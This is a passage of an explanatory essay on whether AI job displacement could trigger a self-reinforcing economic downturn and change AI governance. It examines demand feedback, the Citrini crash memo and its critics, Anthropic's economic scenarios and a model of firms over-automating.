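# Could AI Job Losses Cause a Self-Reinforcing Downturn and Destabilize AI Governance?

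## The question and the economic ideas behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of programmers, analysts, salespeople and managers, and some economists and investors worry about what would happen if companies quickly handed that work to AI. These workers earn well and spend a lot. If many of them lost their jobs at once, restaurants, builders and car dealers would sell less and might lay off staff too. In such a slump, governments might regulate AI more strictly, or they might lose the money and staff to regulate it.

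The worry predates today's AI. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Imas traces it to the writers Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford. Ford argued that mass-market production must eventually decline under heavy automation, because the people who buy the products are the same people who depend on jobs for income. Academic growth models mostly left this out. Gries and Naudé (2018) observed in *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity* that the models were largely "supply-driven", meaning that economists worked out how much an economy could produce and assumed that somebody would buy it. The question reached a wide public in February 2026, when the research firm Citrini published an imagined history of a crash caused by AI. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economics blog Noahpinion distinguished two theses in that post, one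 about which jobs and industries AI will disrupt and one about how that disruption will affect the whole economy. The claim that AI governance will also suffer is a third thesis.

### The chain of claims

The argument is that AI displaces workers, the workers then spend less, firms that sold to them cut jobs too, loans go bad and tax revenue falls, and finally politics and AI governance change. Displacement here means the loss of paid work because AI does the tasks, whether a company lays off a worker or never hires one. White-collar work means professional, managerial, sales and office jobs done mostly with information.

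AI will displace many workers only if it does their tasks well and cheaply and companies use it to produce the same amount with fewer people. Companies could instead cut prices, sell more and keep their staff. Which happens depends heavily on demand elasticity, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulated a labor market in which firms can hire both humans and AI. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points with an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points with an elasticity of 8. At the lowest elasticity, employment fell by 21.6 people, 13.0 of them because of reduced hiring, so counting only layoffs would miss more than half of the loss. The simulation does not estimate the elasticity of demand for specific products such as legal advice or software.

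Spending then falls only if displaced workers cannot make up their lost pay. The income replacement rate is the share of that pay made up by a new job, benefits or other sources. A programmer who finds equally paid work within a month will hardly change what she buys, so the speed of displacement matters as much as its eventual size. Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed), warned in *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel* that job displacement may come before job creation, and that unemployment may rise in between.

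For the downturn to reinforce itself, firms that lose customers must then cut jobs or pay, and those cuts must reduce spending by more than the extra amount spent by everyone who gains from AI. A firm deciding whether to automate has little reason to consider its effect on total spending. According to *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), the firm keeps all the cost savings, while its rivals bear most of the lost sales. Economists call such a loss to other firms a demand externality.

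Credit weakens if the people who lose income owe enough, on mortgages for example, that their missed payments hurt lenders. Public budgets weaken if governments depend on taxing wages and cannot easily tax or borrow elsewhere. For AI governance to change, voters or officials must then connect the slump to AI, or the slump must affect regulators through their budgets. People do not automatically blame a slump on the technology behind it. The collapse of the American railroad boom set off the Panic of 1873, and much of the anger fell on immigrants. According to NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026), the turmoil fed a populist uprising and the country's first major crackdown on immigration.

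Any of these links can hold while the next one fails. In November 2026, Fed chairman Kevin Warsh described a case in which automation pushes unemployment above its full-employment level while the economy grows faster than its long-run average, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). That would be displacement without a recession. Fed governor Michael Barr had described a similar "jobless boom" in a February speech, Fortune (2026) reported. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, quotes Warsh on the opposite case, in which AI disappoints investors, share prices fall, and the economy slows. Unemployment rises in that case too, though AI may not have taken anyone's job. A recession that follows heavy spending on AI is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that displacement caused it.

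### Spending, saving and the labor share

Aggregate demand is total spending on an economy's output by households, firms, governments and foreigners. If it falls, firms have idle capacity and need fewer workers, even if they can still produce as much as before.

The effect of a lost salary on demand depends first on the household's marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of an extra dollar of income that it spends. Someone with an MPC of 0.9 spends 90 cents of an extra dollar and cuts spending by roughly 90 cents after losing one. Richer households usually have lower MPCs because they can draw on savings and already own most of what they want. Well-paid white-collar workers who lose their jobs therefore have more spending to cut, but also more savings to help them avoid cutting it.

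People also spend less when they fear losing income later, which economists call precautionary saving. An accountant who keeps her job but puts off buying a car reduces demand just as a laid-off colleague does, and there are many more people in her position than in his. Automatic stabilizers counteract this drop in demand. They are taxes and benefits that support incomes in a slump without new legislation. For example, a worker who loses her salary owes less income tax and may collect unemployment insurance.

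The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. Total wages equal total value added multiplied by the labor share, an identity that *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses throughout its analysis to link automation to pay. Suppose workers receive 60 of every 100 dollars. If automation lowers their share to 54 percent, output must grow by about 11 percent to restore total pay to its original level.

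### When losses die out and when they do not

Suppose displacement costs workers one dollar of income. They spend less, and the people who would have received that money lose 50 cents. Those people also cut back, and the next group loses 25 cents. The losses halve each round and add up to 2 dollars, including the first. Feedback strength, *f*, is the income lost in one round for each dollar lost in the round before, here 0.5. As long as *f* is below 1 and stays constant, the total loss for each dollar first lost is 1/(1 − *f*).

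| Feedback strength | Total loss after ten rounds | Eventual total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.00 | $2 |
| 0.8 | $4.46 | $5 |
| 0.9 | $6.51 | $10 |
| 1.0 | $10.00 | no limit |
| 1.1 | $15.94 | no limit |

The first dollar counts as round one. Raising *f* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the eventual damage, so when *f* is high, a small error in measuring it can greatly change the estimate.

Much of the confusion in the debate arises because the word "self-reinforcing" fits every row of this table. At 0.5, the initial losses cause further losses that make the recession twice as large and then fade. At 1 or above, the losses never fade. Evidence that laid-off workers spend less, or that shops close near a shuttered office, shows that *f* is above zero, but not that it is close to 1. Even "no limit" only describes the arithmetic. In practice, households keep buying food out of savings and governments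 eventually step in, so *f* would not stay at 1 forever, though a few quarters at that level could do terrible damage.

A made-up household shows what goes into the number. It loses $1,000 of monthly pay, and lower taxes and unemployment benefits make up $400. With an MPC of 0.7, it cuts its spending by 70 percent of the remaining $600, which is $420. If $120 of that would have bought imports, people at home lose $300 of income, and *f* is 0.3. That is well short of a spiral, but it covers only one of four loops that could run at the same time:

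- Displaced workers buy less, and the firms that sold to them cut pay and jobs.
- People who still have jobs fear losing them and save more, which spreads the fall in spending well beyond the workers AI replaced.
- Missed loan payments and forced home sales push down house prices and make banks lend less, so that homeowners and borrowers with steady incomes cut back too.
- Companies under pressure to cut costs in a slump replace more of their workers with software.

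Past recessions provide some evidence for the loop from slumps to automation. NPR cites work by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu on jobs vulnerable to earlier waves of automation. Between 1990 and 2017, 88 percent of the decline in the share of Americans employed in those jobs came during recessions or in the months just before and after them. But NPR also notes that a downturn could leave companies with less money to invest in AI, which would weaken this loop.

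In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht accepts that panics and negative spirals happen but argues that dampening forces are the default in an economy, so anyone who predicts a spiral must give a specific reason why those forces would fail. That seems like the right burden of proof. The most important dampening force is the higher productivity that AI itself would bring.

### Why productivity gains usually sustain demand

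Say a company replaces a $100,000 salary with $20,000 of AI services. The worker has lost $100,000, but the money still exists. The $20,000 goes to an AI company, its chip suppliers and the electricians who wire its data centers. Competition may force the company to pass the other $80,000 on to customers as lower prices, which leaves them more to spend on other things. In *Good Things Are Good*, Barro suggests they could buy longer vacations, home renovations and extra weeks of summer camp, all of which create jobs, though not necessarily where AI removed them. If prices do not fall, the owners have $80,000 more in profit to spend or invest.

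Krugman follows this reasoning in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* and sees no reason to think that disrupting part of the economy would reduce overall demand. He could not come up with any case in which technological disruption of an industry caused an economic crisis, and he points out that the 1990s technology boom brought on a recession only when it ended.

The other part of the standard answer is that new kinds of work appear. Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish three effects. Machines take over tasks (displacement), cheaper production raises demand for labor in the remaining tasks (productivity), and new tasks appear in which people do better than machines (reinstatement). About half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. But they also found that displacement was stronger and reinstatement considerably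 weaker in the three decades before 2019 than in the decades before that. *The AI Layoff Trap* treats it as an open question whether new work will keep pace with AI.

Several things could interrupt this process, including a productivity gain that is too small. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that automation can reduce total demand for labor when the machine is only slightly better than the worker it replaces, especially if that worker was low-paid. This is less likely for white-collar workers because they are highly paid, but a company that replaces good customer support with mediocre AI support would be an example.

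The gains may also go to people who do not spend them. Imas illustrates this with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts using equipment that belongs to 10 owners. When machines take over the fishing, the workers all move to coconuts, fish get cheaper, and everyone may be better off. When machines take over the coconuts as well, the workers have no other work and no income. The owners each want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 units a day although its machines could produce 10,000.

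Imas then gives a numerical example. Workers have an MPC of 0.9 and owners 0.2, and when the labor share falls from 60 percent to 5 percent, output drops by about 48 percent. Because money has moved to people whose spending responds little to changes in income, the average MPC, weighted by income, falls from 0.62 to 0.235, and the multiplier 1/(1 − MPC) shrinks from about 2.6 to 1.3. Output collapses because a large block of spending disappears, but each further lost dollar does *less* secondary damage than before, so even a catastrophic fall in demand need not be a spiral. The result also depends on the assumption that lower prices lead people to buy only slightly more: baseline consumption, the part of spending that does not depend on income, rises only from 38 to 40. If it doubled to 76, output would fall only from 100 to 99, even with a labor share of 5 percent.

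That example also leaves out investment. Normally the owners' unspent money would push interest rates down until other people borrowed it to build things, and demand would recover. This fails if interest rates cannot fall far enough. The economists Fornaro and Wolf argue that a central bank can turn an AI slump into an AI boom, within limits set by inflation and the floor on interest rates. Curran reports in *Cook says Fed may not be able to counter AI-driven job loss* that, according to Cook, lower interest rates may raise prices without bringing jobs back if people are out of work because AI does their jobs and not because customers have stopped buying.

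Krugman allows an exception for debt. If those who lose from AI owe a lot, they may have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. Krugman saw no evidence for this, but data on household and business borrowing can test it.

Imas concludes that output is unlikely to fall outright, since governments would probably respond first, and expects weak demand to slow AI-driven growth without reversing it. The investment firm Citadel went further in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most human work.) Citadel wrote that a "sustained negative demand shock" would require AI adoption to speed up greatly and replace nearly all labor, computing power to grow without constraint, governments to do nothing, and new investment to absorb almost none of the savings. It is hard to imagine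 all of that happening at once, but a bad two-year recession would require much less than a lasting collapse. Job losses would only have to outpace new hiring for a while, with households frightened and government slow to respond.

### What a downturn could change in AI governance

AI governance means the laws, agencies, company rules and international agreements that control how people build and use AI. It could change even without a self-reinforcing downturn, since an ordinary recession is enough to shrink an agency's budget, and job losses in a growing economy may be enough to turn voters against AI companies. Any effects on public support, regulatory capacity and race dynamics could each plausibly go in either direction.

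Public support covers how many people want limits on AI, which limits they want, and whether they care enough to vote on the issue. Job losses from AI might build a majority for strict rules. They might also shift attention from the dangers of the most capable systems to protecting particular occupations.

Regulatory capacity is the money, staff, information and legal authority a government has to make and enforce rules. If tax revenue falls, an agency could lose its technical experts just as its work grows. But frightened legislators could also give it new powers and a larger budget.

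Race dynamics are the pressure on AI companies or states to move faster and less cautiously because rivals might get ahead. If investors pulled out, companies might train fewer large models, and the race would slow. But companies short of cash might instead release products sooner and cut their safety teams. A government facing high unemployment might also be unwilling to hold back the one industry still growing.

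## Scenario exercises: the Citrini memo and Anthropic's projections

Two scenarios have shaped the debate in 2026. CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known by its headline, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", circulated on Wall Street in February. In September, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) modeled the US economy to 2030 for the AI company Anthropic.

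The worst cases in the Citrini memo and Anthropic's projections are similar on jobs and pay. In the memo, unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the labor share falls to 46 percent by mid-2028. In Anthropic's extreme case, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent and the labor share falls to 45 percent by 2030. But the memo's scenario ends in a crash, while the economy in Anthropic's grows by 15 percent a year. The two scenarios differ mainly in whether anyone buys what AI produces.

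Citrini and Anthropic both call their work a scenario, not a prediction, and neither gives a probability. A scenario can show whether a chain of events is consistent and what each step requires, but not how likely the chain is. Adding detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely to come true in full.

### How the crash unfolds in the memo

The memo takes the form of a note to investors dated June 30, 2028. In its scenario, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, has by then fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak. At first, companies lay off office workers, their profits and share prices rise, and they put the savings into more AI.

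Software firms get into trouble first, because AI lets their customers write their own programs or bargain for discounts. In the memo's main example, ServiceNow charges corporate clients for each employee who uses its software. When clients cut 15 percent of their staff, they cancel 15 percent of their licenses. ServiceNow then cuts 15 percent of its own workforce and spends the savings on AI. By early 2027, AI assistants that compare prices and avoid fees also reduce the income of real estate agents, delivery apps and credit card companies.

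In the scenario, the people who lose these jobs are high earners. A product manager on $180,000 a year searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, a quarter of her former salary. Others like her crowd into service jobs and push down wages there, while colleagues who still have jobs save more. High earners can live on savings for two or three quarters, which delays the fall in spending. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

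CitriniResearch says that at this step, a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending, on things like vacations and restaurant meals, by 3 to 4 percent. By the memo's figures, white-collar workers do about 75 percent of that spending. If the 2 percent who lost their jobs were average spenders for white-collar workers and stopped this spending altogether, it would fall by only 1.5 percent. For it to fall by 3 to 4 percent, the people laid off would have to spend much more than their colleagues, or the colleagues would have to cut back out of fear. Both are possible, but CitriniResearch does not derive the number from either.

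The damage then spreads through private credit, which means loans from investment funds instead of banks. Many of these funds had lent to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing. In September 2027 Zendesk, a customer service software company, defaults on $5 billion of this debt. The losses look survivable because investors cannot suddenly withdraw their money from the funds. But some of that money comes from life insurers owned by the firms that run the funds. Regulators make the insurers hold more capital against the bad loans, so the insurers must raise cash or sell assets in a falling market, and share prices crash in November 2027.

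In the memo's scenario, mortgages are the last market to be hit, and they have not yet collapsed. House prices in San Francisco are down 11 percent in a year. Borrowers with excellent credit records are falling behind on payments in areas with many tech and finance workers, though delinquencies remain well below 2008 levels. If the $13 trillion mortgage market collapses, the memo projects that the total fall in share prices would rival the 57 percent drop of the global financial crisis.

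In the memo's scenario, federal revenue runs 12 percent below official projections because the government relies on taxing pay. Politicians argue over direct payments to displaced workers, a tax on AI computing and a public stake in AI profits, but have passed none of them. Protesters blockade the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks. The bills all concern who gets the money from AI, not how companies build or test it, so the memo is little help in judging whether a slump would weaken AI governance.

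CitriniResearch calls this a loop with "no natural brake", but the description combines two processes. In the first, AI improves every quarter and replaces more people, which is a series of new shocks that would continue even in a boom. In the second, companies with falling sales cut more jobs to protect their profits. Only the second process is feedback of the kind that *f* measures, and the memo contains no estimate of its strength. Noahpinion complained more broadly that, without an explicit model, nobody can see exactly why the economy in the memo crashes.

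CitriniResearch sells investment research and runs the top finance newsletter on Substack, so it gains from attention. Its memo names the companies the firm expects to suffer.

### The market reaction

The memo came out on a Sunday. On Monday, February 23, the S&P 500 fell 1 percent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7 percent, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). The card companies named in the memo fell much further. Visa lost about 4.4 percent, Mastercard 6.3 percent and American Express 7.9 percent, according to Jaupi's *Credit Card Stocks Fall After Citrini AI Report*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

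President Trump had just raised tariffs again, and The National's *US markets end lower amid revived tariff concerns and AI displacement fears* (2026) attributed the selling to both tariff concerns and fears of AI displacement. The S&P 500 recovered nearly three-quarters of its loss the next day, according to Choe's *The AI love-hate trade roars* (2026).

Noahpinion doubted that traders had learned anything. Analysts who follow Visa and Mastercard had presumably thought about AI before a blogger named those companies. DoorDash's shares also fell, although rivals could easily have copied its app before AI existed. The episode therefore suggests that a frightening story about job losses can move share prices before many people have lost their jobs, but it is not evidence that the crash is coming.

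### Which replies meet the argument

The fullest reply, Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), came within days. The previous section quoted its conditions for a lasting slump. Citadel Securities is a market maker, a firm that earns money by trading with investors, and it wrote the note for institutional clients, many of whom presumably owned shares that had just fallen.

Citadel Securities' rebuttal opened with current data showing that job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent in a year and that the share of people using AI daily at work was stable. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, treated this as a large part of the refutation. The data was good evidence that no crisis had begun by February 2026, but it cannot contradict the memo, in which the job market visibly weakens only that fall.

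The accounting argument is better, though it proves less than its author suggests. In the memo, pundits speak of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among people. Citadel Securities replied that if measured output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise with it. This rules out Ghost GDP but not the recession, because the same accounting identity holds when output falls to match weak spending, and output in the memo is falling by 2027.

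The memo also contains a joke about how much machines spend on consumer goods (nothing). The obvious answer is that their owners spend. How far this helps depends on who loses the money and who gets it, and one of the memo's own examples makes it possible to work that out. A company spends $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI, then changes to $70 million and $20 million. Workers lose $30 million. The AI supplier gains $15 million, and the other $15 million stays with the company as profit or reaches customers as lower prices. (Elsewhere in the memo every dollar saved goes into AI, which does not fit this example.)

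Suppose the company keeps the $15 million as profit. With Imas's MPCs of 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners, workers cut their spending by $27 million and owners raise theirs by $3 million. If the AI supplier spends its whole $15 million on staff, buildings and equipment at home, total spending falls by $9 million. If the displaced workers draw on savings and cut spending by only 60 cents for each dollar lost, the shortfall disappears. Part of the shortfall returns if the supplier buys its chips in Taiwan. So the reply about profits refutes the claim that AI's output has no buyers, but a smaller gap may remain.

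Citadel Securities also pointed to a physical limit. Replacing office workers on this scale would take vastly more computing power, demand would push up its price, and companies would stop replacing people once AI cost more than they did. Price alone would be a weak constraint in the memo's scenario, where AI does the work of that $180,000-a-year product manager for $200 a month. The price of AI would have to rise 75-fold to match her salary.

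The limit matters more once investment is taken into account. If companies do not build the extra computing capacity, displacement slows. If they do, they pay builders, electricians and chipmakers, which supports demand while construction lasts. Yet in the memo's crisis, data center spending runs at $150 to $200 billion a quarter, or $600 to $800 billion a year. Citadel Securities already put AI investment at about $650 billion in February 2026. In the memo, AI therefore replaces workers on an unprecedented scale with little more investment than before. CitriniResearch's argument works only if AI becomes so efficient that the existing chips are enough, or if the US imports most of the new equipment and so supports jobs in Taiwan and Korea instead. Either could happen, but this is the weakest point in the argument.

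Citadel Securities expected democracies to respond to mass displacement, and Noahpinion thought policymakers know how to deal with a crash if one comes. CitriniResearch had anticipated this objection. In its memo, lower interest rates cannot make human work valuable again, a concern close to the one Cook has raised at the Fed, and the parties cannot agree on relief. The political deadlock is hard to believe, because Congress would have to go through a year of recession and 10 percent unemployment without passing relief, and the memo itself describes how readily the government ran 15 percent deficits during the pandemic. Politicians may well act too late to prevent the first bad quarters, but their response would still slow the downturn.

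Both sides also cited history. Citadel Securities recalled that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that productivity would bring a fifteen-hour working week, but people wanted more things and kept working. That is a reason to doubt that demand would fall short permanently, but it doesn't rule out a shortage lasting two years. In the memo's favor, Lichtenberg reports that the tech analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. This supports the claim that workers can miss out on a new technology's gains for decades. But output kept growing throughout, so the period is a precedent for inequality rather than for a self-reinforcing downturn.

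### The memo's predictions for late 2026

CitriniResearch dated its early steps, which makes it possible to check some of them.

Job openings were the clearest miss. In the memo, they fall below 5.5 million in October 2026, down 15 percent in a year, because white-collar openings collapse while construction, health care and the trades hold up. The preliminary figure for October was 7.739 million, the highest since May 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). The memo was off by 2.2 million and also got the sectors wrong. Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that finance and professional services led the openings. Openings had not dropped as low as the memo's figure earlier in the year either, since their rate bottomed out at 4 percent in December 2025 and was 4.6 percent in October.

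Actual hiring, however, fell by 104,000 in October to 5.365 million, so companies were advertising more jobs while filling fewer. An opening provides no income until someone is hired, and displacement through reduced hiring could continue even while openings are high.

In the memo's scenario, the S&P 500 is near 8,000 and the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, is above 30,000 by October. The S&P 500 was at 7,297 on December 4, according to ABC Bourse's *USA* (2026). That was 7 percent above its close on the Monday after the memo and 9 percent below 8,000. The December level does not show how high the index was in October, especially since *Stocks wrap up negative November on a positive note* (Revell, 2026) reported that stocks fell in November.

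The Nasdaq fell 586 points on December 4 after new revenue figures from OpenAI revived concerns about weak demand, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*. In the memo, share prices fall because AI works too well. The December drop is closer to the case Warsh described, in which AI disappoints.

The prediction for bonds runs into early 2027, so it can't be fully judged yet. In the memo, the yield on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3 to 3.2 percent in the four months after October's job figures, as investors come to expect weaker spending. In early December, investors were still debating whether the Fed would raise interest rates, even though employers had unexpectedly cut jobs in November.

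The missed forecast for job openings matters most because it concerns the first step of the predicted spiral. It shows that CitriniResearch's timetable was wrong, at least for openings. It does not test whether heavy white-collar job losses would cause a spiral, because the economy has not yet lost many of those jobs.

### Tasks, job search and wages in Anthropic's model

Korinek and colleagues used equations instead of a narrative. They work for Anthropic, which sells the AI system Claude, and they measure how much work AI is already used for from records of how people use Claude. An AI company has an obvious reason to favor a model in which AI makes the country richer in every case. But in the model's extreme case, nearly one in five white-collar workers is unemployed, a result unlikely to help Anthropic sell AI.

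The model treats the economy as a very large number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. Each time a task is done, it goes to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. The model divides workers into two groups. The "cognitive" group, 62 percent of workers, corresponds roughly to white-collar workers, and AI affects only this group's tasks. The other group is everyone else, from electricians to cooks.

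Five numbers describe AI in each scenario:

- *m*, the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects
- *d*, how often people actually use it on those tasks
- *a*, the productivity gain each time, in logarithms, so that 0.45 means about 57 percent more output from the same effort
- *ψ*, the fraction of that use in which AI does the work alone instead of helping a worker
- *ρ*, the number of new human tasks that appear for each task AI takes over

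The overall gain in productivity is then approximately

0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*,

where 0.6 is the labor share before AI. In the middle scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, people use it 40 percent of the time, and *a* is 0.45. That gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent.

Whether AI helps workers or replaces them does not change this figure, but it greatly affects who gets the money. In the middle scenario, AI performs 12 percent of all work (0.30 × 0.40). It does three-quarters of that alone, and one new human task appears for every four that people lose. Workers therefore lose a net 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75, or nearly 7 percent, of their tasks, which lowers a labor share of 60 percent by about 4 points. The full solution gives almost the same labor share, 56.1 percent, because two smaller effects nearly cancel out.

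Displaced workers then have to find jobs, often in the other group. Job-search data from 2010 to 2019 imply that looking for work in the other group is about 17 percent as effective as looking in one's own. Korinek and colleagues keep that figure in their modest scenario and lower it to 8 and 4 percent in the other two, reasoning that switching groups gets harder when many people try at once. Displaced workers' chances of finding a job also depend on how quickly employers elsewhere advertise new ones.

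Pay adjusts slowly. If companies could cut white-collar wages at once, they would keep nearly everyone at lower pay. In the model, wages close only half of the gap to that lower level each year, so companies lay off the workers they no longer want at current pay. There is no agreed estimate of how fast wages adjust, and the speed greatly affects the results of the extreme scenario. With fully flexible wages, cognitive workers' pay ends up 42 percent below its path without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them are unemployed. With very rigid wages, their pay ends up 3 percent above that path, and 24 percent are unemployed.

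### Modest, substantial and extreme change

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% before AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
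| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year and unemployment would stay at 3.8 percent. The modest scenario is hard to distinguish from this baseline. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than it did at the height of the 1990s technology boom, but unemployment stays at a level most Americans would consider normal.

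In the extreme scenario, total labor income is almost the same as it would have been without AI. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less, and other workers as a group gain nearly the same amount because their wages are 34 percent higher. Owners of capital get the entire increase in GDP. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would fully compensate the cognitive workers, and add that no transfer on that scale has ever followed a technological change.

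Other workers' wages move in opposite directions in the two exercises. In the memo, former managers move into service jobs in large numbers and push pay down. In the model, demand for building and nursing rises as the economy grows richer, and a shortage of workers pushes pay up. The model's result depends on strong demand for that work, which a slump would remove.

Korinek and colleagues also quantify Acemoglu and Restrepo's point that mediocre automation can hurt workers. In one variant, AI is only as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but it replaces people as thoroughly as in the extreme one, and new capital is scarce. GDP still rises by 7.2 percent, but total labor income falls by 4.3 percent of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gains. This case is probably more worrying for spending than the extreme one, because workers as a whole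 would have less to spend.

### Why these growth figures do not test the spiral

Demand cannot fall short in this model because prices adjust until someone buys everything the economy produces. The model also does not explicitly include households' decisions about how much to save. Korinek and colleagues write that it "cannot generate the negative feedback in which disruption depresses demand", which would lead to more job losses. People in the model are unemployed only because pay falls too slowly or because finding a new job takes time.

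The model rules out a spiral from the start, so its combination of 15 percent growth and 12 percent unemployment is not evidence against the memo. It also makes wage cuts look safer than they may be. In the model, a 42 percent fall in white-collar pay keeps people employed, but if spending could fall short of what the economy can produce, many other companies would lose customers after a pay cut that size.

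Some of the model's omissions can make AI's economic effects look worse than they would be. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language version with an interactive tool, lists policy responses, business cycles and financial disruptions among the things the model leaves out. The model therefore excludes both a downward spiral and the government relief that might stop it. Several outside economists who reviewed the paper also wanted it to be clearer that the model excludes the extra demand from building data centers.

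That extra demand could be enormous. Productivity accounts for less than half of the GDP gain in the substantial and extreme scenarios, and most of the rest comes from additional capital. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. By the paper's figures, the capital stock is normally worth about three and a half years of GDP, so nearly two years' worth of GDP in extra capital would have to be built between mid-2026 and 2030. A country probably could not build that much so fast without huge foreign financing and imports. If it tried, it would first run short of builders and electricity, not customers. Demand would be at risk later, when construction slowed and the office jobs had already gone.

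CitriniResearch thus assumes mass displacement with hardly any additional investment, while Korinek and colleagues assume it with more investment than seems feasible. The effect on demand probably depends on where an actual AI boom would fall between the two.

### How fast displacement might come

In the memo, unemployment rises from 4.3 percent, the rate when the memo appeared, to 10.2 percent by June 2028, or about 2.5 points a year. It rises almost as fast in Anthropic's extreme scenario, which averages 2.3 points a year from mid-2026 to 2030. But the memo's figure includes people who lose their jobs because of the recession, while Anthropic's comes from AI alone. The extreme scenario therefore projects more drastic displacement by AI itself, even though it is more optimistic about growth.

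Outside forecasts range from the modest scenario to the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues place their modest scenario near estimates by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their substantial scenario resembles forecasts that banks and consultants published in 2023, such as one of an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year. The closest comparisons for the extreme scenario are studies of AI that can do most human work and stories such as *AI 2027*. These are forecasts of output and productivity, however, and in the model the same productivity gain can displace many workers or few, depending on how often AI works alone and how many new tasks appear.

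The public expects something in the middle. Anthropic surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. The median result was a 4.2 percent fall in cognitive employment by 2030, with the middle half of respondents between 1 and 9 percent. The typical respondent expected a worker displaced by AI to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal search. Because the model calculated the employment figures from respondents' views on AI and job searches, the figures share its limitations in accounting for demand.

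A fall of about 4 percent over three and a half years might cause few layoffs. In normal times about 0.6 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs every month, so companies could shrink that much simply by not replacing some of those who leave. The harm would fall mostly on people looking for work. In the extreme scenario, the decline would probably be faster than departures alone could produce, so companies would have to lay people off.

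The strong October figures for job openings count against the memo's timetable, but they are about what one would expect in 2026 under any of Anthropic's three scenarios, including the extreme one, because those scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

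## Models of competing firms: why each may automate too much

CitriniResearch described companies laying off their own customers but gave no equations for it. Korinek and colleagues had equations, but companies in their model never run short of customers. *The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University, fills part of this gap. It models why sensible companies would go ahead with mass layoffs even when everyone can see that sales will suffer. Every firm in the model foresees the damage exactly but automates anyway, because most of the sales lost through its layoffs would have gone to its rivals.

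### What a firm saves and what its rivals lose

The model has N identical firms that sell the same product. People do all the tasks at first, and each firm decides what share α of them to give to AI. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so each automated task saves

s = w − c.

Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so the extra cost of fitting AI into the business rises with each task, from zero for the first to k for the last.

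Let η be the income replacement rate and λ the share of their income that workers spend on this sector's product. Each automated task then reduces the sector's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

Because the firms are identical and charge the same price, they share this loss equally, and the firm that automated the task bears only ℓ/N of it. One more automated task is worth s − ℓ/N to the firm, minus the integration cost kα. The firm stops when nothing is left to gain:

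α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss ℓ and stop earlier:

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

The difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is the excess automation caused by the demand externality. A monopolist bears all of the demand loss its automation causes, so its excess is zero.

In the model, a firm's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do, because their layoffs reduce its sales by the same amount whether or not it automates. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy. Even a believable promise from every rival to automate less would not change it.

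### An example with seven firms

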